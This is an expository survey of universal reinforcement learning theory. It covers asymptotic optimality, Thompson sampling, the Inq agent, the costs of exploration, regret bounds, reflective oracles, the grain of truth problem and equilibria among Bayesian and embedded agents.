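No such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount weights are computable. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Choosing down three times in a row lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to at most 0.365, so a strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often. Now consider an environment that is the same until the last time it does so, but where afterwards the third down in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for itself and every later down. The policy never finds this reward, so its value stays at 0.5 or less, while always choosing down is worth at least 0.81.

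No computable policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal. An environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy chooses, so the policy receives no reward. This is Putnam's diagonal argument applied to policies.

Some far-sighted agents also cannot achieve weak optimality, even if they are incomputable. With discount weights of 1/(k(k+1)), the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. A large reward may require choosing the action "down" at every step from t to 2t. To rule out such rewards, the agent would repeatedly have to spend a fixed share of its life exploring, so the average gap would not tend to zero.

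With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal policy. It acts on the first environment in a list of environments that is consistent with the whole history. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it also starts a burst of about log t random actions. The probabilities 1/t have an infinite sum, so new bursts keep starting forever, but they become rare. The first million steps contain about 14 bursts, with about 100 random actions in total if the logarithm is natural. The bursts have to get longer because some rewards appear only after a long sequence of correct actions.

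This policy isn't computable, because no algorithm can always find the first environment that fits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that is limit-computable.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a simpler way to explore. A *Thompson sampling* agent draws one environment at random, weighted by its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the original two-door example, the agent assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that the right door gives a reward. It draws that hypothesis about once in 20 draws, and then opens the door. The probability that it hasn't opened the door after 45 draws is below 10%.

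Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. This holds for every prior that gives each environment positive weight, so even a dogmatic prior cannot make the agent follow a bad policy forever.

The proof relies on the posterior weight of the true environment not tending to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and following the best policy for it. Other environments keep their weight only if their predictions match the true environment's under the policies the agent tries. If one of them wrongly predicts more reward, the agent eventually draws it, tests the prediction and rules it out.

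Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In the paper's counterexample, the agent must take action α twice to get a hidden reward, and the hypotheses differ on when this starts to work. In the true environment it never works, but the agent keeps drawing hypotheses under which it does, so after taking α once it takes α again instead of turning back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses at least 0.045 each time, and with probability one this happens infinitely often.

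Leike and colleagues proved that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, but left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal. Later papers credit them with proving weak asymptotic optimality, but neither property implies the other.

Exploring in this way can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 plays, always using the first machine loses 10 units compared with the best choice. Thompson sampling never draws a hypothesis under which the first machine is best, so it tries the others one by one and loses about 500 units on average. A Bayes-optimal agent would accept the small permanent loss from using the first machine, which asymptotic optimality doesn't permit.

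### An agent that explores in proportion to what it expects to learn

Leike and colleagues also left open whether a randomised policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter constructed one, Inq ("inquisitive reinforcement learner"), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Randomness helps because the agent can keep exploring for ever while its probability of exploring tends to zero.

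Inq considers *expeditions*, plans of m steps that are expected to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. It measures the information gain by the relative entropy between its posterior weights after the expedition and before it. At each step, it takes the next action of an m-step expedition with probability

min( 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain ),

where η is a fixed constant. It does this for every length m, including expeditions that would have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier, so it has some chance of completing each one. The first term keeps the probabilities from summing to more than 1. The rest of the time Inq acts as AIXI would.

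The prior has finite entropy, so Inq can gain only a finite amount of information on average. The expected gain from every expedition therefore tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. When Inq expects to learn almost nothing from even the most informative m-step plan, its forecasts must be accurate for every m-step plan. Inq therefore has the off-policy convergence that AIXI lacks, and the actions it considers best are close to the best.

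The theorem requires a bounded horizon, as with geometric discounting. If the horizon grows, the agent may need to forecast over longer and longer periods before it has learned to do so. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but the question is open.

### What exploration costs in a dangerous world

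The one-way door example shows the danger of asymptotic optimality. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually go through the door in the good environment, because otherwise it would always miss half the reward. Until it goes through, it can't distinguish the good environment from the bad one, so it must eventually go through in the bad one too.

Cohen and colleagues generalise this in their 2020 paper. They assume that the agent is not heading for nearly maximal reward for ever, and prove that if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if there is a recognisable situation that recurs for ever and in which a fixed, computable course of action would bring the event about within k steps with probability at least ε.

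The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose that it takes some course of action only nine times, although the opportunity keeps recurring. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until that course of action is taken a tenth time, and then gives maximal reward for ever. The agent would have the same history in that environment, so it would never collect the reward and would not be asymptotically optimal.

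The event could be the agent's destruction. If stepping to the edge of a cliff carries a 1% risk of falling, the probability of surviving 459 such steps is below 1%, and the agent takes infinitely many. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents if the opportunities continue to make up a positive share of all steps. The conclusion holds for Thompson sampling, Inq and a third exploring agent, BayesExp, even without the assumption about maximal reward.

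Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible, on the grounds that a capable agent in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself. This interpretation is not part of the theorem. Destruction might also become inaccessible because someone built a fence along the cliff, which would leave the agent better off.

They conclude that it can be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, although he realised he might be missing something wonderful.

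Mentee is an alternative to asymptotically optimal agents that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. If its horizon is bounded and its prior includes the mentor's policy, its value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. Doing at least as well as the mentor is a weaker goal than asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't require the agent to try everything.

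Mentee is no safer than its mentor and may be less safe. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, so it may take an untested action that looks worth the risk.

### Regret, and when an agent can recover

Unlike asymptotic optimality, *regret* takes into account the reward an agent has already lost. With undiscounted rewards, the regret after m steps is the highest expected total that any policy could have earned from the start, minus the agent's expected total. An agent learns well in this sense if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that the regret per step tends to zero.

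No agent has sublinear regret in all computable environments. Over m days, an agent that goes through the one-way door after T days has a regret of 0.5 · T in the good environment and 0.5 · (m − T) in the bad one. These sum to 0.5 · m, so every agent has a regret of at least 0.25 · m in one of the two, which is 250 over 1,000 days.

Leike and colleagues identified conditions that exclude such cases. The environment must be *recoverable*, meaning that if an agent behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the optimal policy, the difference between its expected value from then on and that of an agent that was optimal all along tends to zero as t grows. The discount weights must be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Under these conditions, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson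 sampling, has sublinear regret.

Recoverability depends on the discounting as well as on the environment. Suppose a wrong turn is always followed by ten days without reward. With geometric discounting at 0.9, the next ten days carry 65% of the remaining weight at any age, so the environment is not recoverable. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, the next ten days carry only about 0.5% of the remaining weight after a million days, and this share shrinks towards zero, so the environment is recoverable.

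The converse of the theorem is false. An agent with one lever that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0 might pull the worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so its regret is sublinear. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its value is at least 0.1 below optimal at each mistake, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in mean.

### How fast can an agent learn?

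None of these theorems for general environments gives a useful convergence rate. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes, and the 2026 optimality theorem for AIQI gives none either.

No bound for agents can be as good as Solomonoff's bound for predictors. An agent that learns only whether each guess was right can need a number of guesses that grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment, even when every mistake is recoverable. For example, opening a lock with a 40-bit code takes about 550 billion attempts, averaged over all codes.

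The proof for Inq does bound how often the agent explores, but the bound is extremely weak. If the probability of starting an m-step expedition at each step is raised to the power m + 1 and summed over all steps, the expected total is at most m · η/w times the entropy of the prior, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For ten-step expeditions, with η = 1 and w = 2^(−100), the resulting limit on the expected number of steps at which this probability exceeds one in 10,000 is about 10^75 times the entropy.

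Better bounds exist for narrower classes. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies agents that act on the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the history. For a finite class of deterministic environments, it bounds the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than a given amount below the best. The bound exists because either the agent receives the rewards its hypothesis predicts, or a wrong prediction eliminates that hypothesis. With 1,000 candidates, at most 999 can be eliminated. Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.9, a wrong prediction more than 22 steps away lowers the agent's value by less than 0.1, so the value is more than 0.1 below the best at no more than about 22,000 steps.

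Random environments with few states also allow definite rates. For a Markov decision process with S states and A actions, where getting from one state to another takes at most d steps on average, an algorithm exists with regret of order at most d · S · √(A · t) after t steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten states, two actions and d = 5, that is about 0.7% of the maximum reward after 100 million steps, ignoring constants. The agent may also have to work out which features of its history determine the state. If it has a countable list of candidates that includes a correct one, and can always recover from its mistakes, regret of order t^(2/3) is possible.

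## Can universal agents learn to predict one another?

The theorems about Thompson sampling and other exploring agents assume that the true environment belongs to the class the agent considers. That assumption can fail if the environment contains another agent of the same kind. AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments, but *On the Computability of AIXI* showed that AIXI itself is not even limit-computable. If two AIXIs play a game, each one's environment includes the other's behaviour and so may lie outside its hypotheses. If it does, dominance fails and the forecasts are no longer guaranteed to converge. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, called this "a pretty fundamental flaw", since agents in the real world meet others as powerful as themselves.

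The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for players who are uncertain which members of the class they face. Hutter included it in his 2009 list.

### Why a larger class does not help

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. Suppose the players repeat the game forever, each cares only about the current round, and each has a list of deterministic policies the other might follow.

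If player 1's actual policy is missing from player 2's list, we can add it. Player 2 then learns to predict player 1 and shows the opposite side. But this changes player 2's policy, which may now be missing from player 1's list. If we add the new policy there, player 1's behaviour changes too. With deterministic policies, this process can never give both players a list that contains the other's actual policy. If it did, both players would eventually predict each other perfectly and win every round, but only one player can win a round.

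Some small classes of policies contain their own best responses. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. One class consists of the policies that cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. The best response to uncertainty about these policies is also in the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the class no longer contains the best response after adding just "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

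### What a grain of truth achieves

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to equilibrium in repeated games. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way.

Their theorem assumes that the players know the game, see all past moves and hold independent beliefs about each opponent. If every player gives positive probability to the others' actual policies and maximises expected discounted reward, then for every ε > 0 the players eventually behave almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium.

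The proof starts with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which implies that each player's forecasts of the whole future converge to the truth along the actual history. Each player therefore eventually responds optimally to nearly correct beliefs about what will happen, though beliefs about what would happen after other moves may still be wrong. Those errors don't affect the conclusion in a repeated game with known rewards. For example, if two players' forecasts are exactly right, one can construct a true equilibrium by keeping the actual play and having each player react to a deviation as the other expected.

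The theorem does not explain how the players could have such beliefs. Later impossibility results by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young suggested that they could not have them in rich classes.

### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

The solution came from a new kind of oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. A question consists of a machine T, an input x and a threshold p, and asks whether T prints 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle must follow two rules:

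- If T prints 1 with probability above p, the answer is yes.
- If T prints 0 with probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.

In all other cases the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities. These cases arise when T prints 1 with probability exactly p, and can also arise when T sometimes runs for ever without printing anything.

The diagonal argument fails because the oracle's answers can be random. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that T prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, T would print 1 with probability above 1/2 and the oracle would have to answer yes, so q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no, so q would be 0. The only consistent value is q = 1/2.

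Matching pennies works in the same way. Player 1 asks whether player 2 will show heads with probability above 1/2 and shows the more likely side. Player 2 asks the same about player 1 and shows the less likely side. If player 2 favoured heads, player 1 would certainly show heads, so player 2 would certainly show tails, which is a contradiction. Favouring tails leads to a similar contradiction. Both players must therefore show heads with probability exactly 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The players' choices are random because the oracle's answers are, as MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) explains.

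The oracle's probabilities can differ from 1/2. Suppose player 1 still gets 1 for matching on heads but now gets only 1/2 for matching on tails. If player 2 shows heads with probability b, player 1 expects b from heads and (1 − b)/2 from tails. These are equal at b = 1/3, so the oracle's answers must make player 2 show heads a third of the time. At any other value of b, player 1 would strictly prefer one side and player 2 would exploit this.

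To choose between two actions in general, an agent constructs a machine that prints 1 with probability

½ (1 + value of the first action − value of the second),

where values lie between 0 and 1, and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.6 and 0.5 the probability is 0.55, so the answer is yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle picks an action at random, so exact ties cause no difficulty.

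### Why such an oracle exists

A table that gives the probability of a yes for every possible question determines how every machine would behave, and this behaviour determines which answers the rules permit. The table is a reflective oracle if all its entries are among those answers.

For the machine that contradicts the oracle, the permitted answer is 1 when q is below 1/2 and 0 when q is above 1/2. At q = 1/2, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted. The graph of permitted answers against q is a step whose vertical part crosses the diagonal at 1/2. If the oracle could answer only yes or no, the graph would have no vertical part and would jump over the diagonal.

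The Kakutani–Fan fixed-point theorem extends this argument to infinitely many questions at once. It applies because the set of permitted tables is never empty, contains every average of two of its members, and includes all its boundary points. The original proof covered machines that print zeros and ones. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) extends it to machines that print symbols from any finite set, which allows for games in which the players have different actions.

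A fixed-point theorem doesn't show how to find the oracle, but Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm that approximates one in the limit. At level k, it considers tables for the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It runs each machine for k steps, treats unfinished runs as having no output, and rejects tables that already violate the rules. It then tries to extend a surviving table to level k + 1 and backtracks if no extension survives.

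A rounded-off version of a true reflective oracle passes the test at every level, so the search never runs out of tables. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the search backtracks to it only finitely often. Every answer therefore eventually settles, which makes the resulting oracle limit-computable. The search is far from practical because level 10 already has about 10^30 possible tables.

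Reflective oracles cannot solve the halting problem. If one could, a machine could use it to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about that machine, and then do the opposite. The computed answer would be definite, whereas the oracle may answer a direct query at random.

### A class that contains its own agents

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define new versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI, in which the hypotheses are programs that may consult the oracle. To sample the next symbol from the mixture of these programs, one draws a program according to its prior weight, simulates it to check whether it reproduces the history, and draws again if it doesn't. If the mixture gives the history probability 2^(−20), this takes about a million draws on average.

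Leike and colleagues developed this into a solution to the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every environment that a program with the oracle can generate. If a program sometimes stops producing output, the oracle redistributes the missing probability, so every member of the class is a proper probability measure. A program can find a forecast to within 1/1,024 by asking the oracle ten questions with different thresholds. It can therefore calculate the forecasts of a mixture over the whole class, so the class contains such a mixture.

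The class also contains the environments that Bayes-optimal agents create for one another. With an oracle that breaks ties and fills in missing probability, a program can carry out an optimal policy for any environment in the class. Combining this policy with the rules of a game gives another program, so the resulting environment is also in the class. If the oracle is limit-computable, these optimal policies are too, whereas ordinary AIXI is not.

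If all players know the game and one another's programs, they can even use the oracle to find a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which each player would respond optimally after every possible history, including those that never occur. Players who have to learn about one another get weaker guarantees.

### Bayesian players in a known game

The 2016 paper suggested that its class also satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but did not fully prove it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* does. Suppose the players know the computable, infinitely repeated game they are playing, and each models each opponent with a mixture that dominates all policies computable with the oracle. If the players maximise expected reward and use the oracle to break ties, the class contains their policies too. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so with probability one the players eventually behave almost as they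 would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, even if they do not know that their opponents are Bayesians.

In matching pennies, nearly short-sighted players approach a 50:50 choice between heads and tails. This is surprising because a Bayesian never needs to randomise to maximise its expected reward. The players randomise here only because their two actions have equal value and the oracle chooses between them.

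The class avoids Nachbar's impossibility result because it violates one of his conditions, called purity. Purity requires that, for every randomised policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only picks actions the randomised one takes with at least some fixed probability. One policy that breaks this condition queries the oracle at step t for the action that the t-th machine in a list would take, then takes the other action. If that machine is deterministic, the policy gives the machine's action at step t probability zero, so no deterministic machine in the list can always choose actions that this policy might take.

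Foster and Young add a small random real number to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so Bayesian players stop randomising and cannot both learn to predict each other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* replies that its theorem doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs and that the oracle can influence the players' mixtures enough to create exact ties.

Because of its restriction on payoffs, the theorem leaves out almost all of Foster and Young's games if the oracle is fixed before the payoffs are drawn. The paper shows that a suitable reflective oracle can make any one probability measure computable, but no single oracle does so for all of them.

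### When the players must also learn the game

Bayesian players may never reach equilibrium if they do not know the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, where player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two of every three rounds and player 2 wins the other. Either player could win every round by changing policy.

A dogmatic prior, under which any deviation almost certainly brings zero reward forever, can keep each player from changing its policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of player 2's policy never falls below about 0.3, which is higher than the value of any deviation under the prior. Both players' priors contain the truth, and both players forecast their own futures accurately. If the players knew the game, they could not hold these beliefs about the rewards.

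Thompson sampling overcomes such priors because it keeps testing alternatives. Leike and colleagues proved that if every player is asymptotically optimal in mean over the class, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player is within ε of the best response tends to 1. This holds in any multi-player game that a program with the oracle can generate, including games with hidden moves and games that never repeat. The players need not know the rules or even that other players exist.

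The proof follows quickly from asymptotic optimality. For each player, the game and the other players form a single environment in the class. The player's expected shortfall from the best attainable value therefore tends to zero, and Markov's inequality bounds the chance of a large shortfall. For example, once two players each have an expected shortfall of 0.001, the chance that either is more than 0.05 below its best response is at most 4%.

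The theorem also requires the players' policies to be computable with the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* proves that Thompson sampling meets this requirement if the prior weights sum to 1 and a program can calculate them to any precision. The usual weights 2^(−K) can sum to less than 1, and then sampling an environment may never finish.

### Agents that see themselves in others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead gives each agent a prior over whole universes, which include its own behaviour as well as everyone else's. The agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in. The grain of truth condition now requires the agent's mixture to dominate the true universe. This is again circular, because changing the prior changes the agent's behaviour and hence the universe it has to predict.

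The main theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which each agent knows its own rewards and sees all moves. Besides the grain of truth, it assumes that each agent gives positive probability to every finite history. Then, for every ε > 0, the agents eventually reach an *ε-subjective embedded equilibrium* with probability above 1 − ε. There, each agent acts optimally by its own beliefs, and its forecasts of what will actually happen are within ε of the truth.

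If an agent's prior treats its own policy and the others' as independent, its actions give it no evidence about theirs, and the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's. If the prior allows the policies to be correlated, agents can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts defection. Suppose two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior.

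Let p be the current probability of a copy, and let c be the chance that an independent opponent cooperates next. The expected rewards are:

- 2(p + (1 − p)c) for cooperating
- 1 + 2(1 − p)c for defecting

The difference is 2p − 1, so the agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Each round in which both defect makes this more likely. If m is the prior probability that an independent policy would have defected in every round so far, then p = α/(α + (1 − α)m). Here is an illustration with α = 0.2:

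| Rounds of mutual defection | m | p | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if 30% of the prior weight were on policies that always defect against a defector, m could never fall below 0.3, p could never rise above 0.45, and both agents would defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, so the prior alone determines which one occurs.

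The paper argues that Occam's razor favours a large α. If one agent takes 500 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 500 bits, while one with two unrelated agents takes about 1,000. But this compares individual universes, and there are vastly more pairs of different agents than pairs of copies. The total weight α depends on how briefly the universal machine can express "use the same program twice", so the choice of machine matters here too.

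An agent in equilibrium can also be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose the opponent is not a copy of the agent, but defects for three rounds and then always cooperates, whatever the agent does. The agent would see the same history as in the table and would cooperate for 2 a round, although defecting would earn it 3.

To satisfy the grain of truth condition, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the reflective-oracle construction to agents of this kind. It also proves that an alternative exists, called the Reflective Universal Inductor. This is a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use.

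### Which oracle, which equilibrium, and how fast

The theorems based on reflective oracles assume that all players share one oracle, but many such oracles exist. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each uses an oracle to predict which side the other will take, then chooses the same side. It is consistent for an oracle to predict left for both drivers or right for both. If the drivers use different oracles, one may go left and the other right, making both predictions wrong.

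*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* concedes that the assumption is hard to justify for separate agents. The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent that uses the oracle to predict both itself and its environment. The paper also speculates that members of a common culture might share something similar to an oracle. It leaves open how special reflective oracles are among the possible solutions to the grain of truth problem.

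Sharing an oracle does not ensure a good outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, permanent defection is an equilibrium in which each player gets 1 per round. In another equilibrium, both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for ever. Neither defects first, so each gets 2 per round. A player who did defect first would get 3 once and 1 from then on, for a discounted average of 1.2. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that Thompson samplers may end up defecting, depending on their priors and on chance.

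The theorems also do not bound how long the players will take to get near equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says that its agents' forecasts converge very fast, citing bounds like Solomonoff's, but these limit only the total error, not how late the errors occur. The equilibrium theorem for Thompson samplers in unknown games does not even bound the total shortfall.
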